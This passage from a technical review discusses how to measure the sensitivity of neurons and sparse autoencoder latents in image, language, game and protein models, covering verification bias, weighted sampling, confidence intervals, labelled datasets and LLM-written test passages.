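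Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer on biopsy | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

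Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each cancer found among them represents about ten. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57 per cent. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction, which assumes that the choice of whom to biopsy depended only on the scan result.

Labelling only a unit's active examples is an extreme form of the same mistake. Similarly, if a study gave biopsies only to people with abnormal scans, every cancer it found would be one the scan had caught, and the scan's measured sensitivity would be 100 per cent however bad the scan was. The automated scores described earlier add a few random inactive examples and pool them with the active ones, which has the same problem as the uncorrected 91 per cent.

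The corrected figure can still be very uncertain. If the biopsies of people with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77 per cent. It would have been 87 per cent with one cancer and 100 per cent with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced that figure to 70 per cent.

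### Sampling the inactive inputs

Lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence have to estimate how many relevant ones they missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes the usual method, which is to read a random sample of the retrieved documents and another of the rest. For a unit, let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of active and inactive tokens, n₁ and n₀ the numbers labelled from each group, and r₁ and r₀ the numbers of those that have the concept. Then

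$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{N_1 r_1/n_1}{N_1 r_1/n_1 + N_0 r_0/n_0}$$

A uniform sample of inactive tokens is inefficient because misses are rare. In the running example, 10,000 labelled inactive tokens would contain about four misses on average, but any number from one to eight would be unsurprising. One miss would give an estimated sensitivity of 0.86, and eight would give 0.43. The estimate also tends to be too high. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 0.25 but the average estimate was 0.31, even though 3 per cent of the unretrieved documents were relevant. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to take a small sample, since it is less likely to contain a miss.

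A weighted sample makes better use of the labels. Researchers choose inactive tokens more often when a quick detector suggests that the concept is present, then count each confirmed miss as 1/q misses, where q is the probability of choosing that token. This removes the bias from favouring those tokens, as long as every inactive token has some chance of being chosen.

Suppose a keyword search flags 5,000 of the inactive tokens in the running example, including 360 of the 400 misses.

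| Group | Tokens | Labelled | Instances found | Estimated instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 800 | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Inactive, flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 36 | 360 |
| Inactive, not flagged | 994,200 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 600/960, or 0.63, which is close to the true value of 0.60. But finding no instances among 2,000 unflagged tokens rules out only rates above about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the rate were that high, there would be almost 1,500 further misses and the sensitivity would be 0.24. Lowering the upper limit to 150 further misses would take about 20,000 labels from the unflagged group. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from text that looks unrelated to the concept. Skipping this group would save labels, but the result would describe only instances that the keyword search can find.

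In the crowdsourcing study, weighted sampling reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. However, Oikarinen and colleagues were estimating correlation, so they favoured images that both activated the neuron strongly and seemed to contain the concept. In the running example, their rule would choose a given hit about 1,250 times as often as a given miss. This makes sense for correlation because hits contribute most to it, but a study of sensitivity needs to use far more of its labels on inactive inputs.

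### Uncertainty in the result

For a sensitivity or other proportion *p̂* measured on *n* independent instances, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a unit is active on 8 of 10 instances, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. The simpler textbook interval, *p̂* ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.55 to 1.05, although a proportion cannot exceed 1. If the unit is active on all ten, the textbook interval has no width, while the Wilson interval starts at 0.72. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both kinds in simulations and found that textbook intervals were too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 observations, the 95 per cent textbook intervals contained the true value only 92.5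 per cent of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

These formulas assume that instances are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If a latent misses one Arabic word in an article, it will probably miss the same word further down. Survey researchers measure this effect with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1), where *n̄* is the average number of instances per document and ρ is the correlation between instances in the same document. If 1,000 instances come from 20 documents, with 50 in each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 15.7 and the sample is equivalent to about 64 independent instances. For a sensitivity of 0.60, the interval widens from 0.57–0.63 to 0.48–0.71.

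Researchers rarely know ρ, but they can resample whole documents. They draw as many documents as they started with, allowing repeats, recalculate sensitivity from all the instances in them, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results forms the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with 82 scientific papers and redrew its estimates of the detector's error rates each time, so the interval also included uncertainty about the detector. The interval will still be too narrow if there are only a few documents. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups, which here are documents, as a standard minimum. Adding documents therefore helps more than adding tokens from the same ones.

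Choosing the best-scoring unit also inflates its score, sometimes by a lot. Suppose 1,000 latents each have a true sensitivity of 0.5, and researchers test all of them on the same ten independent instances. The best one will almost certainly be active on nine or more, giving it an apparent sensitivity of at least 0.9. Measuring the chosen unit's sensitivity on separate data avoids this. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise recommend separating the data used to write a label from the data used to test it. The data should be split by document, because if tokens from one document were in both sets, some of the chance matches would carry over.

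Singling out the worst units exaggerates misses in the same way. Tian and colleagues' study used ten passages per latent, so if all 1,347 interpretable latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less by chance. The study found 82, so chance could account for a substantial part of them. But chance would almost never produce a score of 0.2 or less, so the 23 latents in that range are much better evidence of poor sensitivity. For claims about many individual units, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Both have to include every unit the researchers tested, even those they did not report.

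## Testing units against labelled images, game positions and annotated data

Researchers can avoid many detector errors by testing units on data that people have already labelled, or that a program can label exactly. Labelled datasets exist for photographs, the grammar of sentences and the working parts of proteins. In a board game, the list of moves determines where every piece stands, so a program can replay the game and label each position without error.

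These studies differ in what they count as one instance. Oikarinen and colleagues list some that count whole inputs and others that count tokens or pixels. Biologists count amino acids or letters of DNA.

| Data | One instance | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | a photograph | people, who sorted them into 1,000 categories |
| Photographs (Broden) | a pixel | human annotators, for most concepts |
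| Sentences with marked grammar | a token | linguists |
| Chess and Othello games | a piece on a square | a program that replays the moves |
| Proteins (Swiss-Prot) | an amino acid, or a domain, which is a section of a protein | expert curators |
| Genomes (JASPAR) | a letter of DNA | a program that searches for known patterns |

### "Object detectors" in image networks

Some researchers used to call a unit an "object detector" if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) also tested such units on images outside the top 60. They ran AlexNet, an image network from 2012, on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and studied 5,210 of its units.

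Unit 1199 in AlexNet's fc6 layer appeared to detect monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed one. But the data contained 1,241 monarchs, so at a threshold that only those 60 images exceed, the unit's sensitivity is 0.05. A threshold of zero raises sensitivity to 0.94, but precision drops to about 0.01 because the unit is also active on about 120,000 other photographs. The unit's activation was exactly zero for the remaining 72 monarchs, yet AlexNet classified all of them correctly, so it must have recognised them through other units.

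Some threshold in between might still have worked. The researchers therefore measured what share of a category's images activated a unit more strongly than every image from every other category. The best score for any unit was 0.08, again for monarchs. One mislabelled photograph can ruin this score, but the results were similar when the researchers allowed 5 per cent of the images above the threshold to come from other categories.

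Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that maximised informedness, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. The best unit scored 0.91, yet they report that over 99 per cent of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. (A score of 0.91 implies at most about 98 per cent, but the difference is minor.) They call this share the false-alarm rate, but it is one minus precision, and the false-alarm rate as defined earlier is at most 0.09. A unit can score this high even when most images above its threshold are not monarchs, because informedness, like AUC, ignores prevalence, and only one photograph in about 580 showed a monarch.

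Another popular measure, class-conditional mean activity selectivity, compares the average activation on a category, μ_A, with the average on everything else, μ_B:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\mu_A + \mu_B}$$

About two thirds of the units studied in layer fc7 scored above 0.9, meaning their average activation was at least 19 times as high on one category as on the rest. However, a unit that is active on only one image in the dataset gets a perfect score for that image's category. One unit scored 0.94 although only 11 of its 100 strongest images came from the category. Another scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws.

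Gale and colleagues then tested 49 units that other researchers had labelled as bus detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The labels came from Network Dissection, which compares the pixels where a unit is active with the pixels that show the concept. It accepts a unit if the intersection over union exceeds 0.04, equivalent to an F1 of only 0.08. The new test used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses.

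| Unit | Network trained to recognise | Buses on which it is active | Other images on which it is active | Buses among its 100 strongest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unit 20 | scenes | 99% | 49% | 53 |
| VGG-16, unit 131 | scenes | 94% | 22% | 8 |
| GoogLeNet, unit 824 | scenes | 100% | 91% | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, unit 582 | objects | 100% | 83% | 58 |

At a threshold of zero, these units respond to nearly all buses, but also to many other things. Unit 131 had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 49 units but was still active on about 22,000 images without a bus label. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Unit 582, which had the most buses among its top 100 images, has a sensitivity of 0.19 and a precision of 0.58 at the higher threshold.

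Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their results are strong evidence that the units they tested do not track ImageNet's categories, but a unit could still reliably detect something else. The researchers suggest that the monarch unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a bus unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm, though this can't explain false-alarm rates of 22 per cent or more.

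Later studies of image models mostly test sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons, and label each photograph with several attributes instead of one label. The 2026 study of concept annotations described earlier is an example.

### Neurons and annotated text

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied a similar test to seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They collected labels for over 100 concepts. Linguists had marked the parts of speech, the online database Wikidata supplied facts about people, and a program guessed the programming language of source files. They then trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons. A classifier that uses one neuron is just a threshold on that neuron's activation.

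The best single neuron for a concept had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a randomly chosen neuron. An F1 score doesn't determine sensitivity, but it does set a minimum. For a given sensitivity, F1 is highest when precision is 1, so

$$F_1 \le \frac{2 \times \text{sensitivity}}{1 + \text{sensitivity}}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} \ge \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An average F1 of 0.83 implies an average sensitivity of at least 0.71. This lower bound is useful because many studies publish only F1.

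Gurnee and colleagues also read precision and sensitivity separately, as clues to what a neuron responds to. In the largest model, one neuron had high precision but low sensitivity for verbs. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other grammatical types. A second neuron was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Each neuron responds to a fairly regular group of words that cuts across the linguists' categories, so neither is simply a bad verb detector.

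Good labels do not help much if the test leaves out the difficult negatives. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, so its sensitivity was above 0.90. But in ordinary text, fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score.

A unit's measured sensitivity also depends on what counts as one instance. To find neurons for French, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage and compared it with the passage's language. They point out that this method can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, which would have nearly perfect sensitivity to French passages but low sensitivity to French tokens. The same problem affects programming languages. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, which are notes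 in ordinary English. If every token in a Python file is labelled as Python, these neurons miss instances, but it is just as reasonable to say that the comments are mislabelled.

### Chess and Othello positions

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, removed this kind of doubt by using two language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random games of Othello. Earlier work had found that both models represent the board internally. The labels recorded whether a given piece stood on a given square, which gives 768 properties in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello.

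The team trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on each model and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the latent and threshold with the highest F1 for each property, and averages these best scores over the set *G* of all properties:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

Here *i* runs over the latents and *t* over thresholds from 0 to 90 per cent of a latent's maximum activation.

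Board reconstruction uses groups of latents. For each board property, the researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that the property was present whenever any of these latents was active. They then averaged the F1 scores of the predicted boards.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
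|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best autoencoder | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Same, for a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two scores differ so much because many latents respond to combinations of pieces. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" is active only when there is a white knight on f3, but it misses every position with that knight and no white pawn on e4. Other latents can cover those positions. By the formula above, a reconstruction score of 0.85 means the groups had an average sensitivity of at least 0.74 to the pieces on a chess board. In Othello the minimum is 0.90. (An appendix gives the chess score as 0.67, which would lower the minimum to 0.50, and doesn't explain the difference.) This is the best evidence so far for the idea, suggested by the Arabic latents, that a set of latents can cover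 a concept that each of them mostly misses.

Coverage is less informative about single latents. An F1 of 0.48 could mean a sensitivity of 0.32 with perfect precision, or the reverse, and Karvonen and colleagues do not report sensitivity and precision separately.

The linear probes are a valuable control because they recover almost the whole board. When a latent misses a knight, the model's activations usually still contain the information. That may not be true of two other concepts the team tested: forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. The best latents had F1 scores of only 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins, but the linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67. Low sensitivity to forks may therefore be due partly to the model rather than the autoencoder.

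Even exact labels can be too easy to predict. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that tracks only the move number would appear to track their positions. An autoencoder on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for reconstruction when the team included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it excluded them. Similarly, the best latent for "the player to move has a queen" had an F1 of 0.93 in a chess model with random weights, so the 0.96 in the trained model does not by itself show that the latent detects queens.

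### Proteins and genomes

Biology has far more concepts than chess, and experts have labelled many of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model takes each amino acid as a separate input. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) compared latents from one such model, ESM-2, with 433 concepts from the Swiss-Prot database. They chose the best latent for each concept on 25,000 proteins and scored it on another 25,000.

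One of their latents activates on exactly two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of certain enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision was perfect on the 45 such proteins in the test set. Its sensitivity was 1.0 if each domain counts as one instance, but only 0.011 if each amino acid does, because the domains are hundreds of amino acids long.

Simon and Zou therefore calculated precision per amino acid and sensitivity per domain, and combined the two in a modified F1. This is sensible for finding latents that recognise a type of domain, but the sensitivity is easy to misread, because a domain counts as hit whether the latent is active on two of its amino acids or two hundred. Long domains are also easy to hit by chance. A unit active on a random 1 per cent of amino acids would hit about 84 per cent of domains with 180 amino acids. Its modified F1 would be low because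 its precision would be very low, but its sensitivity alone would be misleading. Up to 2,548 latents in a layer had a modified F1 above 0.5 for some concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) kept this way of scoring. *RumiFold* (2026), which studies a language model trained to fold proteins, enlarged the catalogue to 562 concepts for single amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins. It also used a stricter control, in which a latent received a label only if it beat an untrained autoencoder of the same size on new proteins. Only 13.7 per cent of the latents passed, and most of those were active on a few amino acids in each member of a protein family.

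About 1% of the labelled latents responded to a particular kind of amino acid. The next table lists the F1 scores of four of these latents and the lowest sensitivity possible at each score.

| Concept | F1 | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Histidines that bind ubiquinone | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cysteines in disulfide bonds | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Signal peptides | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Cysteines in iron–sulfur clusters | 0.64 | 0.47 |

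These are some of the best matches, so typical latents probably do worse. Only 19 of 69 concepts for active sites, where an enzyme's chemistry takes place, had their own latent.

Expert labels are also incomplete. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated a latent for the Nudix box, a short pattern found in certain enzymes, although Swiss-Prot listed no Nudix box in it. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the protein has one. *RumiFold* counts missing annotations as negatives, so it treats its scores as lower bounds. This holds for precision, but the measured sensitivity could be too high if the curators and the latent miss the same instances.

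In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found less consistent sensitivity. They compared latents from HyenaDNA, a small model of human DNA, with JASPAR's list of sites on chromosome 14 where regulatory proteins may bind. Precision was relatively high, but sensitivity varied from latent to latent. They attribute this to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA. That may be true of the binding sites, which are hard to label because a matching pattern does not prove that a protein binds there. But sensitivity also varied among latents for the single letters A, T, C and G, which have unambiguous labels, so the misses there need another explanation.

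### Whose categories the labels express

As with the apostrophe latent, an accurate label can still describe the wrong concept. Earlier researchers had failed to find white and black pieces in the board-game models with linear probes, but the probes succeeded when the pieces were labelled "mine" (belonging to the player to move) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent). A latent that is active exactly when the player to move has a knight on f3 would miss every instance of "white knight on f3" that occurs on Black's turn. Its sensitivity under that label would be about one half, even though the labels are accurate and the latent responds to every instance of its own concept.

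Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by recording activations only just before White's moves, when "white" and "mine" mean the same thing. As a result, their test can't distinguish a latent that follows "white" from one that follows "mine". They did find a latent that was active for a knight on e2 on Black's turn and on e7 on White's turn. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight one square from the opponent's back rank, a category not on their list.

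Gurnee and colleagues were similarly surprised by neurons that seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete. Most turned out to respond to the sport as a whole, and the ice-hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. They warn against assuming that a model's categories will be "convenient or familiar to humans".

Even experts sometimes define a category in more than one way. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests latents against two sets of labels for helices, the coiled sections of a protein. One set comes from Swiss-Prot and the other from DSSP, a program that classifies the protein's shape. A latent's sensitivity could differ depending on which set is used.

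Researchers can also compute new categories instead of taking them from a database. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used descriptions of the bends and twists of the protein chain around each amino acid to train a classifier to predict where a latent would be active. In the final layer of ESM-2, these descriptions predicted activity better than chance for 94 per cent of latents, against 68 per cent for InterPro's labels. The descriptions also distinguished latents that shared an InterPro label. Some apparent misses may therefore occur because a database category combines several shapes, only one of which activates the latent.

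However, beating chance is an easy standard to meet. The geometric test also can't measure a latent's sensitivity to a shape, because Setlur and colleagues tested each latent only on the proteins that activated it most.

Many latents match no existing category. Less than 20 per cent of the latents that Simon and Zou studied match a Swiss-Prot concept. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared 82,525 latents from a model of gene activity in single cells with five biological databases, and only 52 per cent had a statistically significant match in any of them. To test an unmatched latent, researchers have to describe a new concept and then find unlabelled instances of it.

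## Using language models to find or write the test passages

A language model can pick out passages that contain the concept from ordinary text, or it can write new ones. This helps with vague concepts like neuroscience, which a character rule can't identify the way it can identify Arabic script. Turner and colleagues filtered ordinary text in 2024, and Tian and colleagues had a model write passages in 2025. Their results seem to disagree sharply about how much latents miss.

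### Filtering ordinary text

Turner and colleagues tested the four latents that Templeton and colleagues had described in most detail, which were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. They used a language model to filter existing text because the model then only has to recognise the concept. A model that writes the test passages also has to produce all the ways the concept occurs in real text, in the right proportions.

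For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. The prompt contained the snippet, a short description of the concept, and instructions to reason in writing about how often the text mentioned or alluded to the concept and how central the concept was to the text's meaning, then give a relevance score from 0 to 10. Snippets that scored at least 9 formed the test set.

The team then ran Claude 3 Sonnet on each snippet within a longer stretch of text and counted a latent as responding if it was active on any of the snippet's 128 tokens. This rule is generous, since a latent active on a random 1 per cent of tokens would count as responding to 72 per cent of snippets. Even so, the latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not respond to most of the snippets in their test sets.

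The Golden Gate Bridge latent went untested because the filter found too few snippets about the bridge. If a concept occurs in one snippet in 50,000, a sample of 160,000 contains about three instances, which is too few for a useful Wilson interval. Collecting 100 instances would take 5 million ratings.

Some of the published misses are more convincing than others. The passage on scar tissue and axons is plainly neuroscience, and a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines is fairly clearly about transit infrastructure. The example for tourist attractions describes the temple of Angkor Wat, its religious meaning and an invasion in 1177. Claude gave it a 9 but wrote that the text does not explicitly discuss tourism. The description in the prompt covered monuments as well as tourist destinations, so whether this is a miss depends on which of the two the latent is supposed to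 detect.

### Which latents responded instead

Turner and colleagues also counted how many of the test snippets activated each of the other latents in the dictionary. The three well-known latents ranked between the top 0.1 per cent and the top 10 per cent. In a dictionary of one million latents, this means that between 1,000 and 100,000 latents were activated by at least as many snippets. Many of these may be active on a lot of text.

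The most responsive latent for brain sciences seemed to detect descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects, which often have nothing to do with the brain. The researchers could not interpret the most responsive latent for transit infrastructure. The best result was for tourist attractions. A latent for the history of such places was active in every snippet with a score of at least 9, but not in every snippet when the cut-off was lower.

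The tourist result is also some evidence that the filter worked. If many of the snippets had been rated incorrectly, a latent for the history of tourist attractions would probably have been inactive in some of them. The transit result doesn't provide similar evidence, because nobody knows what its best latent detects.

On tokens that the original latents missed, the researchers often found other latents that probably help to represent the concept. One tended to be active very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences latent was often inactive. Among the 50 most responsive latents for each concept, different groups of snippets activated different groups of latents. The filter had therefore collected several kinds of passage that the model represents quite differently.

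Turner and colleagues concluded that a latent may be only "subtly related" to the concept in its label. They argue that if an autoencoder describes a model faithfully, some combination of interpretable latents should account for every clear instance of a concept, but they could not find such combinations. In the worst case, the dictionary lacks some of the information in the model. Chris Olah makes this seem plausible in the same set of research notes, reporting that an autoencoder with 13 million latents has latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also has information about the city's small coffee shops. Anthropic asks readers to treat all these notes as preliminary, like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

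### Writing new passages from examples

Tian and colleagues worked from a latent's activating examples rather than a description of it. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it. They took the ten with the strongest activations and sampled the other five at random, favouring stronger activations. They then cut each passage down to the active token and the ten tokens on either side.

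They then marked the active tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to write new passages that kept what the examples had in common and varied only in the ways the examples did. For a latent active on the word "resource" in programming text, the new passages included a question about setting up a resource directory for a web application. The latent's score is the share of ten new passages that activate it.

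Tian and colleagues avoided descriptions mainly because a failure may come from a flaw in the label rather than in the latent, as with the apostrophe latent. In early trials, giving GPT-4.1-mini an automatically written label as well as the examples made its passages less likely to activate the latent. They think this is because such labels are sometimes too general.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the label matters. One latent in the paper responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt", so passages written from the label did not activate it reliably. The paper's "clarity" score, |2 × AUC − 1|, compares a latent's activations on passages written from its label with its activations on random text. If ties count as half, clarity is roughly equal to the latent's sensitivity to the written passages, by the earlier approximation of AUC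 for sparse units.

Changing only the labels raised average clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents. The first set of labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, and Puri and colleagues generated the second.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses latents to explain predictions about clinical trials, tests whether a latent is more active on passages written for its own label than on passages written for other labels. This is a reasonable check that the label is not arbitrary, but a weak test of sensitivity, because a latent could pass if it was active on two of ten passages for its own label and on none of the others.

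But without the label, the method can't test whether a latent responds to everything the label covers. Tian and colleagues say their method measures sensitivity as if they had a perfect explanation, one precise enough to produce convincing new examples "but nothing broader". A latent that responds to only a small part of neuroscience can therefore get a perfect score, even if everyone calls it the neuroscience latent.

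### How the latents scored

Tian and colleagues first studied an autoencoder with about one million latents and an L0 of 107, trained on Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested had high sensitivity scores. The exceptions include 82 of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. These 82, described earlier, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

Across all the latents, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the interpretability score, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence of high sensitivity. Some latents had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most of those the researchers inspected had a clear meaning that the automated score did not reflect.

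The researchers also checked for copying, since new passages that repeated the examples would make the test easy. A new passage and an example shared a run of at least five tokens in about 3.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 3.7 per cent for pairs of two examples. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore not copying long stretches of text, although its passages were slightly more alike than the examples were.

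A less obvious problem is that the new passages often put the word that should activate the latent near the start. In about 30 per cent of them, five or fewer tokens came before it, and the latent failed to activate more often in these passages. Of the eight latents with an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because the passages began with the target text. Such latents may need some preceding text to respond, in which case they would miss the concept less often in ordinary documents than their sensitivity scores suggest.

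### What the filters remove

Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled from the large autoencoder passed two filters. A latent needed at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and at least 90 per cent of its examples still had to activate it after the researchers shortened them. Many latents fail the second filter because they depend on earlier text that the shortening removes. Without this filter, a latent could score badly on new passages just because they were short.

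Tian and colleagues report that, across 112 smaller autoencoders, the second filter removed an average of 36 per cent of latents and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The autoencoders came from SAEBench, a public collection for testing autoencoder designs, and were trained on either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, a small research model. In the next table, the figures for 65,000 latents are averages over seven designs.

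| Model | Latents in the autoencoder | Sensitivity before the filter | Sensitivity after | Latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,000 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 4,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 21% |
| Pythia-160M | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 58% |
| Pythia-160M | 65,000 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 35% |

Neither column gives the sensitivity of a typical latent. Before the filter, some latents appear insensitive only because the passages were too short for them. After it, the figures are high partly because every remaining latent had already responded to nearly all its own shortened examples. A latent that responds to short passages about watermelons will probably respond to more of them. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simple latents and suggest using longer passages in future.

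### Dictionary width and L0

Tian and colleagues measured the effect of width, the number of latents in an autoencoder, on sensitivity in 29 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma 2 models. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. The share of passages that failed to activate the latent therefore roughly doubled, from 6–8 per cent to 13–15 per cent.

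At a given width, autoencoders with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. The paper uses "sparsity" to mean L0, so its statement that sensitivity increases with "sparsity" means that the less sparse autoencoders had higher sensitivity.

The filter complicates the comparison because it removed 51 per cent of latents at the smallest width and 79 per cent at the largest. However, the decline with width remained when the researchers changed the filter's cut-off and when they reweighted the latents to give every autoencoder the same mix of common and rare ones.

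In SAEBench, wider autoencoders also had lower sensitivity in all seven designs when L0 was near 80. These included Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. But the differences after filtering must be small, since the averages in the table are almost the same at every width. Before filtering, the Gemma averages fall steadily from 0.92 to 0.83. In these smaller autoencoders, most of the decline is among latents that the filter removes.

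Puri and colleagues found a similar decline using labels. Going from about 16,000 latents to about 65,000 lowered average clarity from 0.57 to 0.46 with their own labels and from 0.43 to 0.29 with Neuronpedia's. They suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the latents harder to describe. This may partly explain their own results, but it can't explain a decline in Tian and colleagues' test, which uses no descriptions. Feature absorption is another possible cause, since a larger dictionary contains more specific latents, which can fire in place of general ones.

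In the more recent *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to L0 instead of width. They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents on each input, so L0 is at most *k*. They defined sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of *k*, and reported averages for latents active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs, which they call rare.

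| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by about 15 percentage points as *k* rose and barely changed with width. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that sensitivity generally increased with L0. The TopK design can't fully explain the difference, because their study also included TopK autoencoders.

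The two studies tested latents of very different frequency. Tian and colleagues' autoencoder has a million latents and an L0 of 107, so the average latent is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. The "rare" latents in the GPT-2 study are at least 50 times as common. The GPT-2 study also averaged the model's activations over a whole text before applying the autoencoder, so it did not measure whether a latent responds to individual tokens.

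Changing *k* probably also moves some latents into or out of the rare group. With a width of 3,072, a latent is active on average on up to 1 per cent of inputs when *k* is 32, and on up to 4 per cent when *k* is 128. Part of the decline could therefore come from comparing different sets of latents.

The same paper contains some support for an effect of width. When the researchers increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 9B, keeping *k* at 64, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.672 to 0.647. The evidence that sensitivity declines with width is therefore reasonably good, at least in large dictionaries, although the size of the decline depends on the test. The effect of L0 is still unclear, and testing the same autoencoders with both kinds of passage would help settle it.

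### Why the two methods can disagree

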